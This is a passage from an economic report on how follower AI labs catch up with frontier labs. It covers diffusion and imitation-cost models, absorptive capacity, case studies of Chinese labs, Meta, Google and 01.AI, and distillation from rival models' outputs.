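The finding that 22 of the 27 countries below the minimum fell behind is weaker evidence than it sounds. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated the minimum from the same growth figures they used to check it, and they acknowledged that this was not a formal test. The contrast with other countries is also weaker than they suggested. They wrote in the draft that 49 of the 84 countries outgrew the United States, but the growth rates they listed show only 32 doing so. By those rates, 29 of the 56 followers above the minimum (52 percent) also grew more slowly than the United States, compared with 81 percent of the countries below it.

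Nancy Stokey's *Catching Up and Falling Behind* (2012) finds a similar pair of outcomes with a different model. An economy either keeps pace with the frontier or stagnates at a minimal level of technology that does not depend on the frontier. In her simulations, policies that helped technology flow in raised growth much more than education subsidies did.

### How much do labs learn from the leader?

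No study has measured g and c for AI labs directly, and estimates of how they compare differ widely. In the base case, the follower's own research supplies 1.2 of its growth rate of 2.30, and learning from the leader supplies 1.1, or 48 percent. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI development, uses a similar model in which a follower's speed is its own research plus a share of the gap. In one of its calibrations, the follower closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month, and 81 percent of its initial progress comes from diffusion. That figure depends on assumptions about the present lag and about how long the follower would take to draw level if the leader stopped.

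tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, divided the capabilities of Chinese models in much the same way. One part is homegrown and comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The other derives from the United States, through channels such as distillation, espionage and smuggled chips. This roughly matches the split between g and the diffusion term, except that smuggled chips would raise g. They consider the split more important than the lag itself, because it determines how the gap would change if American labs slowed down.

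Some evidence suggests that the diffusion term is smaller than it looks. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that developers' scores improved most from one model to the next in the capabilities where they were behind, as a catch-up model predicts. But among developers whose old models were equally good, those facing a stronger best rival did not release better new models. If followers were learning from the leader, a stronger leader should have helped them. The paper suggests that diminishing returns could explain the catch-up instead, because a weak capability may be easier to improve than a strong one, whatever rivals are doing.

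If followers catch up by learning from the leader, a leader that kept its methods secret would slow them down, but secrecy would matter much less if they catch up because early gains are easier. The leaderboard result does not show which explanation is right, because the analysis removed anything that raised all developers' scores in the same quarter, and so would miss the effect of a new method that spread through the whole industry within a few weeks.

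### Copying costs more near the frontier

In all of these equations ideas reach the follower for free. Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1997), in *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth*, assumed instead that the follower pays to copy, and that copying is cheaper than inventing only over some range. As Benhabib and Spiegel summarised the model, the cost of copying one more technique rises as the follower gets closer:

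cost of copying = η × (A/T)^σ

Here η (eta) sets the general level of costs and σ (sigma) how steeply they rise. If σ is 1, copying the next technique costs twice as much for a follower at half the leader's level as for one at a quarter of it. The follower's growth rate is P, the resources it can put into copying for each technique it already has, divided by this cost. Setting that equal to the leader's growth rate gives the ratio at which the follower settles:

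T/A = (η × λ ÷ P)^(1/σ)

Much as in Nelson and Phelps's model, the follower ends up a fixed distance behind, but the distance now depends on what the follower spends. Doubling P halves the ratio if σ = 1 but divides it by only 1.41 if σ = 2. The formula applies only while copying is cheaper than inventing, which stops being true once the follower gets close enough to the leader.

Nelson and Phelps took the frontier's growth rate, λ, as given, so their model doesn't explain why the leader invents. Barro and Sala-i-Martin concluded that where property rights over ideas are weak, leaders have too little incentive to invent and followers too much incentive to copy. Easier copying could therefore slow the leader as well as speed up the follower, so a smaller gap might partly reflect a frontier that is advancing more slowly than it could.

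## How ideas leak from leaders and what copying costs

Barro and Sala-i-Martin assumed that copying is cheaper than inventing until a follower gets close to the leader. How much cheaper depends on how much of the leader's knowledge leaks and how much work a follower still has to do once it has that knowledge.

### The routes ideas take

Leaders' ideas spread most openly through publication. OpenAI published a paper describing the design of GPT-3, its large 2020 model, but has kept most details of its later models secret. Some followers now publish more than the leaders do. DeepSeek, for example, has published two methods that any lab can use: multi-head latent attention, which cuts the memory a model needs while it writes an answer, and GRPO, which trains a model by rewarding its better answers.

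Unwritten know-how spreads when people change jobs. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) draws on earlier research that treats staff moves as a main way technical knowledge passes between firms. It argues that the effect may be powerful in AI because people learn the skills by working at firms with advanced systems. But many of these moves favour the leaders. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), puts junior researchers' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

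Researchers also talk to each other across company lines. In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield reported how fast information leaked between rivals in industries other than AI, using data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and they knew in detail what it was and how it worked within about a year. The best follower AI labs trail the leader by only five to eight months, so either AI methods leak faster than this, or followers often match the leader's results before they know the details.

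Rivals can also learn from a released model without any leak. Its speed, price and typical mistakes give clues to how the developer built it, and rivals can distil it by training their own models on its outputs. A release also proves that something is possible. After Roger Bannister ran the first sub-four-minute mile in 1954, several other runners did so within two years. Ho suggests that AI breakthroughs have a similar effect, because other labs put far more effort into an approach once they know it works.

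### What imitation cost in older industries

For a 1981 study, Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner collected figures on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, according to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated the cost and time of imitation. The cost covered everything from applied research to building a plant and starting to sell, including getting around any patent. The time ran from the start of the imitator's research to the launch of its product.

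On average, imitating a product cost about 65 percent as much as developing it and took about 70 percent as long. For about half of the products, however, imitation cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent as much as innovation. For about one in seven, it cost at least as much as innovation, often because the innovator had know-how from long experience with related products. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, traced much of the variation in cost to three factors: the share of the innovator's spending that went to research, whether the product was a drug that needed regulatory approval, and whether it was a new use for a material that another firm had patented.

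Patents did little to prevent imitation. Rivals imitated about 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years, and the median patent raised the cost of imitation by 11 percent. For two products without patents, the firms thought a patent would have made imitation easier, because they would have had to disclose their secrets.

The firms in Mansfield's survey kept launching new products although copying cost two-thirds as much as innovating, mostly because they expected to make money even after imitators arrived. Cheap copying could still have slowed them, as Barro and Sala-i-Martin worried, because the survey could not show how many projects the firms never started.

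These ratios do not translate directly into a lag, because the lag also depends on when the imitator starts. Suppose that the leader needs D months to develop something, the follower starts S months after the leader did, and imitation takes 70 percent as long as innovation. Then:

lag = S + 0.7 × D − D = S − 0.3 × D

If a new kind of model takes the leader 12 months to develop and the follower starts on the day of its release, the lag is 12 − 3.6 = 8.4 months. If word gets out halfway through development and the follower starts then, the lag is 8.4 − 6 = 2.4 months. A leak during development can therefore shorten the lag more than anything the follower learns after the release, if the follower believes the rumour enough to act on it.

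### AlphaFold 2, GPT-3 and o1

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, won a prediction contest in late 2020. Within seven months, a small academic team had a rival, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not its exact architecture or training method, which DeepMind published on the day RoseTTAFold came out. According to Ho, RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3 percent on the contest's measure of how well predicted and true shapes match, against 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much computation in training. Knowing the outline and that the method worked was enough to get the team most of the way quickly, but the details it lacked probably mattered a good deal.

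Copying can be slow even when the knowledge is public, as GPT-3 shows. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022) examines nine models similar to GPT-3. It finds that free software tools and publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up its rivals, while access to compute was a significant barrier. Rethink Priorities, which published the study, dates the first better model, DeepMind's Gopher, to seven months after GPT-3, and the first equally good model with open weights, from Meta, to 23 months after. Both companies were rich, so the difference in timing reflects priorities as well as costs.

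Copying was much faster after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Several labs followed within months, including DeepSeek, which released R1 four months later. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with very roughly 4 × 10^25 for o1. Ho has heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks, though it did not release a reasoning model until February 2025. If the story is true, missing knowledge may explain little of a release lag. OpenAI presumably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so all of these lags are minimums.

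Labs can copy reasoning quickly partly because they can add it to a model they already have, without repeating the main training run. A new method for the main run would take longer to copy, even if every rival learned of it on the same day.

### How long open models take to match each new kind

Cloutier and colleagues, at the research firm SemiAnalysis, measured this delay for three periods, which they call early scaling, reasoning and agentic. They chose separate benchmarks for each period and ran most of the tests themselves, with open models set up as users would have run them at release. They scored each model as a percentage of the period's best result on each benchmark, then averaged the benchmarks with equal weights. The closing time is how long an open model took to match the average score of the closed model that began the period. For the agentic period they tested two starting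 models, because experts disagree about which one led.

| Period | Starting closed model | Open model that matched it | Closing time in months | Closing time in frontier releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B | about 17 | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 | 3.6 |

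The first closing time counts from March 2023, when OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models take half as long to catch up in each new period. That fits well if the agentic period starts with Opus 4.5, but if it starts with GPT-5.2, the time fell by only about 30 percent. They chose Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on the team's own benchmarks.

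Frontier labs also sped up. The average interval between their releases fell from 213 days in the first period to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. The last column of the table divides each closing time by that interval. By this measure, followers have not become quicker and may have become slower. Releases are not a fixed unit of progress, since a lab that releases more often may improve less each time. But the models in the previous section also predict shorter closing times when a leader accelerates and its followers learn no better than before.

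Cloutier and colleagues note that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their composite, yet SemiAnalysis's staff still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. They also warn that developers can train for public benchmarks and that safety testing delays the release of closed models. Longer testing cannot explain why closing times fell, however, because GPT-4 was released 218 days after it finished training, while Fable 5 probably waited about 114 days.

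A closing time also doesn't measure how far a follower is behind the leaders' newest models. By the time R1-0528 matched o1-preview in May 2025, Google and OpenAI had both released stronger reasoning models.

### Does copying favour the follower?

Copying narrows a gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, and Ho doubts that it helps the follower much more. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese followers MiniMax and Z.ai put together. If a new method doubles the efficiency of both sides, that ratio stays the same.

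Ho gives three reasons for doubt. Ideas also flow to the leaders, who read the academic literature, use what followers publish and hire followers' researchers. Copying a method usually requires a new training run, which might take three months, and at the current pace the frontier advances by about 3.5 points on Epoch's index in that time. And MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not removed their need for research. Ho also cites a finding that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10 percent. He considers this benefit too small to offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

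Ho is probably right that copying cannot make up for a tenfold shortage of chips, but it can limit how much the leader's better methods widen the gap. Suppose the leader has ten times the compute and its methods become three times as efficient every year. A follower that never improved its methods would face a 30-fold gap in effective compute after one year and a 90-fold gap after two. A follower that adopted each method six months late would face a constant gap of about 17-fold (10 × √3). If the follower publishes its own inventions, the leader can adopt them too, so the follower gains little ground.

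The experiments are open to a different reading as well. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final training runs made up only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. If most of the cost lies in finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer can skip much of it. Such a competitor should spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. Denain and Wu used the stock-market filings of two followers to check:

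| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Other research compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

For each dollar spent on final training, Z.ai spent 78 percent as much as OpenAI on total research compute, and MiniMax spent 42 percent as much. Mansfield's 65 percent falls between these figures, but that may be coincidence. Denain and Wu consider their evidence inconclusive because it covers three companies and has wide margins of error. If MiniMax's video models are excluded, final training's share of its total research compute spending drops to about 12 percent, although that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on those models.

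In absolute terms, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute outside its final runs, and each of the two followers spent less than a twentieth of that on everything, so they cannot have repeated OpenAI's search for what works. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because the followers' models were weaker than the best American ones and some of OpenAI's experiments were for products it had not yet released. Still, even a follower that uses most of its compute for experiments may be spending far less than it would have without a leader to follow.

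A lab that copies a leader's methods must still pay for the final training run, so those methods are worth less to a lab that cannot afford one. The cost of that run is growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars, rising about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If that continues, the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027.

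In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They sought to estimate how much training compute, methods shared across the field, and methods particular to one developer each contributed to performance on a difficult multiple-choice test. Compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models. Shared methods raised effective compute 7.5-fold over the period, while the compute used to train the top-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold.

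The 5,000-fold figure probably overstates growth at the frontier, because the best early model in the sample was Meta's Llama 2 70B, even though GPT-4 was already available. The compute estimates are based on each model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, so they leave out experiments. The data also end before most reasoning models appeared. The study could therefore easily have missed much of what o1's imitators gained by copying. Still, it suggests that a leak of ordinary training methods would not let a lab with far fewer chips match the best model.

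Some know-how may be hard to transfer even within a company. After allowing for compute and release date, Mertens and colleagues found that a major developer's models at the 90th percentile turned compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Specialised models account for some of this difference. The rest may reflect know-how like the kind that made one in seven of Mansfield's products as expensive to imitate as to invent.

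## Why some followers keep up and others fall behind

A method can be public and still be useless to a lab that lacks the experience to apply it. Firms gain much of that experience by doing research. *Innovation and Learning* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1989) argued that firms do research partly to invent things and partly to be able to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. A firm that gives up research to rely on other people's may therefore lose the ability to use freely available knowledge.

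### Research as a way of learning

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, developed the idea further. In their model, a firm's new knowledge comes from its own research plus the share of outside knowledge that it can absorb:

new knowledge = M + γ × (θ × R + T)

M is the firm's own research, R is its rivals' research, θ (theta) is the share of R that leaks, and T is useful knowledge from outside the industry. γ (gamma) is the firm's absorptive capacity, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises with M.

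Suppose that rivals do 200 units of research, half of it leaks, and universities add another 20, so that 120 units of outside knowledge are available to every firm. A firm that does no research absorbs none of this and gains nothing. A firm that does 10 units of research and can absorb half of the outside knowledge gains 10 + 60 = 70 units. If it doubles its research to 20 units and its absorptive capacity rises to two-thirds, it gains 20 + 80 = 100. The extra 10 units of research bring in 30 more units of knowledge, 20 of which come from other people.

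A firm's own research matters most when outside knowledge is hard to learn because it is complex, unwritten, fast-moving or not aimed at the firm's needs. If anyone can understand and use the knowledge, research adds nothing to the firm's absorptive capacity. Much of what AI labs know is unwritten, and the field moves very fast.

A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. It stops noticing which developments matter, so it sees no reason to return. Each step it misses also makes the next one harder to learn, so returning may be a bad investment even after it realises what it has missed. When calculators changed from electromechanical to electronic parts, for example, several manufacturers left the business.

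Cohen and Levinthal tested their model on data from 1975 to 1977 covering 1,719 business units of 318 American firms, and on a survey in which research managers rated how relevant various sciences were to their industry. They reasoned that basic science is harder for a firm to use than applied science because it isn't designed for the firm's needs. If firms do research partly to learn, they should do more research where basic science matters. An extra point of relevance for a basic science, on a seven-point scale, was associated with research spending that was higher by 0.19 percent of sales. For an applied science, it was associated with spending that was lower by 0.08 percent of sales. Computer science was an exception among the applied sciences, with an effect similar to that of some basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that this was because it had been advancing so quickly.

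In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more on research where more knowledge leaked, apparently because there was more to absorb. This weakens the fear that leaks always discourage research, but the test is indirect because it measures what firms spent, not what they learned.

### Evidence from industries, firms and countries

Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen (2004), in *Mapping the two faces of R&D*, looked at productivity itself, using data on industries in twelve OECD countries. They let research raise growth in two ways:

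effect of research on growth = ρ + δ × (distance from the leader)

ρ (rho) represents invention, which helps every industry, and δ (delta) represents learning, which helps an industry more the further it is behind. If ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.8, for example, and distance is the natural logarithm of the productivity ratio, an extra percentage point of output spent on research adds 0.4 points to growth at the frontier and 0.4 + 0.8 × ln 2 ≈ 0.95 points in an industry that is half as productive. Griffith and colleagues found that research mattered for both invention and catching up. Schooling also played a major role, while trade had only a small effect.

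The logistic model from earlier in the report treated the follower's own research (g) and its diffusion rate (c) as separate numbers, but if both depend on the same research staff and experiments, a cut to those will reduce both. In the base case the follower trails by about 7 months. Lowering g alone by 10 percent lengthens the lag to about 9 months, and lowering both by 10 percent lengthens it to about 12. If both fall by 15 percent, the follower drops below the threshold and keeps falling further behind. A small research cut could therefore make a lab close to the threshold fall behind permanently.

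Catching up has also become harder for ordinary firms. *The Best versus the Rest* (Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, 2019) uses company accounts from 24 OECD countries to compare the most productive 5 percent of firms in each industry with the rest. Between 2001 and 2013, output per worker grew by about 2.8 percent a year at the leading manufacturers and 0.6 percent at the others. In services the figures were 3.6 and 0.4 percent. As a result, the ratio of the leaders' output per worker to that of other firms rose by about 30 percent in manufacturing and 47 percent in services. Higher prices charged by the leaders explained only a small part of the increase.

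Andrews and colleagues also estimated how strongly a firm's growth responded to its distance from the leaders. That response weakened by almost 30 percent between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, with most of the fall before the financial crisis. A follower would then need a gap about 43 percent wider (1 ÷ 0.7) to get the same boost from learning. The divergence was especially strong in information services, where serving one more customer costs almost nothing. The top 2 percent of firms there also pulled away from the rest of the top 5 percent.

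The study cannot show that knowledge spread more slowly, because its productivity measure also reflects management, training and anything else missing from company accounts. An earlier version of *The Best versus the Rest*, published by the OECD, suggested that laggards may have found it increasingly costly to move from an economy based on production to one based on ideas, or that new competitors may have found it harder to enter the market. The gap widened most where governments had done least to open markets to competition, which supports the second explanation.

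Laggards may also give up. *Uneven Firm Growth in a Globalized World* (Sui, 2023) found that firms with smaller market shares were less likely to hold any patents, a pattern that studies limited to firms with patents miss. In her model, a firm far behind gains little from one successful project because it would still be too far behind to win customers. It therefore does less research, which, in Cohen and Levinthal's account, also makes it worse at learning.

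For countries, capital may matter more than research does. Parello and Venturini (2025), in *Knowledge gaps, convergence, and growth*, built a model in which a follower must pay to adapt the leader's technology, and the cost rises with k, the leader's capital per worker divided by the follower's. Adapting it pays only if:

m × (1 − k^(−a)) > f × k

Here m is the share of sales that firms keep as profit, a measures how well the follower absorbs the technology, and f sets the cost of adapting it. With illustrative values of m = 0.3, a = 0.5 and f = 0.03, the two sides compare as follows:

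| Leader's capital per worker ÷ follower's (k) | Gain from adopting | Cost of adopting | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.026 | 0.036 | No |
| 2 | 0.088 | 0.060 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.120 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.205 | 0.300 | No |

A follower close to the leader has too little to gain, so it can match the leader's growth without ever catching up. A follower far behind faces rising costs while the gain levels off.

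In data on 179 economies from 1950 to 2019, Parello and Venturini found that countries benefited from the leader's knowledge once they had roughly a quarter as much capital per worker as the United States. The effect did not depend on schooling or on the country's own innovation. This seems hard to reconcile with Cohen and Levinthal, although new machines carry knowledge, so investing in capital is partly a way of learning.

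Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, found that countries acquire capital more easily than skills or productivity. They calculated that a country starting in the lowest group takes, on average, 16 years to leave it for capital per worker, 32 for schooling and skills, and 44 for productivity. Countries with below-median schooling and skills took 79 years to leave the lowest productivity group, while those above the median took 28. Imam and Temple found no stable threshold of schooling, only a tendency for better-educated countries to move up sooner, and they do not claim that schooling was the cause. They give the example of tractors imported into sub-Saharan Africa, which often stood idle because fuel, credit and repair shops were harder to obtain than the tractors themselves.

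### Why imitation stops working near the frontier

A follower can do well by copying at first and then find that copying no longer works. Aghion and Jaravel (2015) show why in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, using the exponential form of diffusion. The follower's growth is g, which comes from innovation, plus c × (T/A − 1), which comes from imitation. T/A is the leader's productivity divided by the follower's, and in their version c measures how hard the follower works at imitation. Suppose that g is 2 percent a year and c is 10 percent. If the leader is four times as productive, imitation adds 30 points of growth and innovation adds 2, so the follower should put nearly all its effort into imitation. If the leader is only 1.1 times as productive, imitation adds 1 point, half as much as innovation.

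Adopting technology and inventing it also need different organisations. Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti (2006), in *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth*, argued that countries far from the frontier do best by investing as much as possible through existing firms and managers, even if some are mediocre. Managers' skill matters more for inventing a technology than for adopting a known one, so countries near the frontier need to pick the best people and drop the rest. In the 2002 version, Acemoglu and colleagues add that countries that cannot make this switch never reach the frontier. Firms that do well under the old system may bribe politicians to keep it.

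Aghion and Jaravel report a similar pattern among American states. Spending on research universities raised growth more in states near the productivity frontier, while spending on two-year colleges did more for states further behind. Nearly 40 percent of the overall effect came from skilled people moving to the more advanced states. A place that trains researchers but cannot keep them is therefore partly funding its rivals' research.

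The best follower labs are between the two extremes. In the base case, the leader has 3.8 times the follower's effective compute, and the follower gets about half of its growth from learning from the leader and half from its own research. Such a lab cannot rely on copying alone. Some of the leaders' methods may also work less well for it. Epoch AI's Anson Ho points out that the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, saves more compute the larger the training run, so it helps labs with many chips more than labs with few.

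### What the Chinese labs had

An AI lab's absorptive capacity depends on at least four things. The lab needs staff who can judge which outside ideas are worth trying. It needs compute for experiments, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. It needs engineering systems that keep thousands of chips working together and can run the practice tasks used to train reasoning models. And it needs data, including those tasks.

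Moonshot's use of Muon shows how published research, skilled researchers and compute work together. Muon is a rule for adjusting a model's weights during training. The researcher Keller Jordan published it in late 2024 after trying it on small models. Moonshot's researchers worked out two changes that made it work at larger scale, and reported in February 2025 that it then needed about half the compute of the standard rule. That July they released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a version of Muon. Any lab could have read Jordan's work, but using it took people who could guess why it might fail on a large model and enough chips to test their guesses.

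DeepSeek and Z.ai had also built up experience early. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had assembled about 10,000 advanced chips for its own research before the United States restricted their sale in 2022. DeepSeek's engineers later trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips with deliberately slowed connections, and wrote low-level software to get around the limit. Z.ai grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University and published a model with 130 billion parameters in 2022, before ChatGPT. Staff did not need experience abroad either. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work.

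A shortage of chips may even have helped followers. Epoch AI's Ho suggests that it gives labs more reason to try risky ideas that would save a lot of compute, while labs doing very large training runs lose more when an experiment fails. But he notes that most major inventions, including reasoning models, came from labs with plenty of compute. Those labs also pay better, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

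The follower labs' success is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Parello and Venturini. In the figures that Denain and Wu compared, OpenAI spent about 23 times as much as Z.ai on research compute, far beyond a fourfold gap, yet Z.ai has stayed within months of the frontier. Software methods may be cheaper to adapt than factories.

Alternatively, the Chinese labs may have kept pace without being unusually good at learning. Epoch AI's Ho guesses that the ratio of American to Chinese compute has hardly changed, which could by itself explain a steady lag. If so, the lag should grow as American companies finish data centres with millions of chips. Tang Jie, who founded Z.ai, has said that the gap may already be widening.

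### Meta and Google

Meta had the chips that the Chinese labs lacked and a record of good research, but by early April 2026 it was almost 19 months behind the frontier. Its capital spending in 2025 was about $72 billion, mostly on data centres and equipment, although much of that capacity serves its social networks and advertising. Its research laboratory, founded in 2013, created PyTorch, the software that most labs use to build models.

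Meta's trouble may have been in how knowledge moved within the company. Cohen and Levinthal stressed that an organisation's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of its employees', because what one group learns has to reach the group that can use it. From 2023 Meta had a research laboratory and a separate product group that built its Llama models. Results could have been lost between them, though outsiders have little direct evidence that they were.

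In mid-2025 Meta tried to buy capabilities it lacked. It paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. It also put Scale's chief executive in charge of its AI work and hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This resembles the switch Acemoglu and colleagues describe, from investing through existing managers to selecting new ones.

Cohen and Levinthal doubted that firms could buy absorptive capacity quickly. Much of what a research team knows is unwritten and specific to its employer, and new technical staff take time to become useful. Meta did better than that suggests. About ten months after the Scale deal, Muse Spark cut Meta's lag to under five months. But the new staff joined a company that already had chips, working systems and experienced researchers, and the same hires would probably have achieved much less at a company that lacked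 these.

Meta has one of the largest computing budgets in the world but has not caught up. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder model 44 points on its Intelligence Index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. The testers scored the standard version, not Muse Wonder Full, so the score may understate what Meta can do.

Google also fell behind despite its wealth. Its researchers invented the transformer in 2017, but OpenAI released ChatGPT first, and Google's first model in GPT-4's class reached users in February 2024, almost eleven months after GPT-4. But Google had kept doing research, and it designed its own AI chips. In April 2023 it merged its two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, ending a split rather like Meta's. It first led Artificial Analysis's index in November 2025 and returned to first place in October 2026 with Gemini 4 Carbon.

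Google's recovery fits the idea that a firm with deep knowledge of a field can catch up quickly once it decides to. But Google also had more compute than almost anyone, so the recovery doesn't show how much its research contributed.

### A lab that left, and the limits of the comparison

01.AI, a Beijing start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, stopped trying to keep up with the leading labs while it was still doing well. In October 2024 its Yi-Lightning model ranked sixth on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers, and Lee said it had cost about $3 million to train. Three months later he said that 01.AI would stop training very large models because a start-up could not afford to continue. Most of the team that had trained them moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba, and by March 2025 01.AI was selling business software built on DeepSeek's models.

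01.AI's exit looks like Sui's account, in which the reward for one more step no longer covers the cost. A lack of absorptive capacity did not drive the company out, since it could evidently learn from others. If lockout works as Cohen and Levinthal describe, returning would now cost far more than staying would have, because the people who knew how to train such models have left.

Mistral is harder to explain if research talent decides the outcome. Its three founders came from DeepMind and Meta, where they had worked on some of the best-known language models of the time, and in 2023 its staff would have looked at least as promising as Moonshot's. In August 2026 it was still almost 20 months behind.

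These are only a handful of labs, and their results were known before anyone picked them as examples. Someone who knows that Meta fell behind will look for a flaw in its organisation, and would probably have praised the same organisation if Llama 4 had done well. Abramovitz's notion of social capability had this weakness too. Also, no two of the labs differ in just one input. Google, for example, had both more chips and a longer research record than Mistral. Money and good researchers can also be a result of success as well as a cause, because a lab with a strong model finds it easier to attract both.

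A test that followed every lab from a fixed date would be better, especially if it used each lab's research staff, staff turnover, experiment compute and spending on data to forecast its lag a year or two later. Labs publish little of this information, although stock-market filings are starting to reveal some. The forecast would also have to account for followers training on the answers of rivals' stronger models, which may leave them much less to discover for themselves.

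## Training on a rival model's outputs

Distillation lets a follower learn from a stronger model, called the teacher, without knowing how its developer built it. In the method that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the weaker model, called the student, learned to match the probability that the teacher gave to every possible output. Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal enough of these probabilities, so a rival has to train on the text the model produces instead.

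### From questions to a trained student

The follower first needs good questions. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in *How distillation is used today* that good questions are often the hardest part to get, and that a typical set has about a million. The follower sends the questions to the teacher model, discards poor answers and trains the student model to predict the remaining answers piece by piece, much as it earlier learned from web pages.

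AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report of 17 November, describes a small example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

The most valuable text to train on is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports a test in which Anthropic trained student models on the output of its own Claude Opus 4.8. Students that saw the full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming repairs, while those that saw only summaries scored 71.8 percent.

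A teacher model can also grade a student model's answers or write practice tasks for it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader.

### Why it mainly helps labs that are behind

Distillation gives a follower some of the leading model's skill but not the method that produced it. A researcher hired from the leading lab brings a method, which the follower still has to make work. Distillation also requires no leak, because the follower can train on the outputs of the leader's own product.

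A lab with few chips can also use the leader's compute by buying answers from its model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to train many times on the answer to one expensive query. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert similarly calls distillation a shortcut to more compute for any lab that has money but cannot get enough chips.

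Training on a rival model's outputs, or distillation, helps the leader much less than a follower, because a weaker model's outputs can rarely improve a stronger model. In the logistic model, distillation raises the diffusion rate c, and the follower's growth from learning is c × (1 − A/T), where A/T is the follower's effective compute as a fraction of the leader's. Raising c by 0.3 adds 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 to the growth rate of a follower at a quarter of the leader's effective compute, but only 0.03 at nine-tenths.

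Leading labs distil their own models, mostly to make smaller and cheaper versions. Sometimes the distilled model outperforms the original. Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, partly because it had been distilled well from Opus. A follower could in principle surpass a rival's model in the same way, but it would need strong training methods of its own.

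### How much compute it saves

DeepSeek's release of R1 provided useful public evidence about training on another model's outputs. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), to pass R1's abilities to smaller models, including several versions of Qwen2.5. Epoch AI lists the smaller models' scores on AIME, a hard school mathematics competition; MATH, a set of easier competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

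| Model | Parameters in use at a time | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

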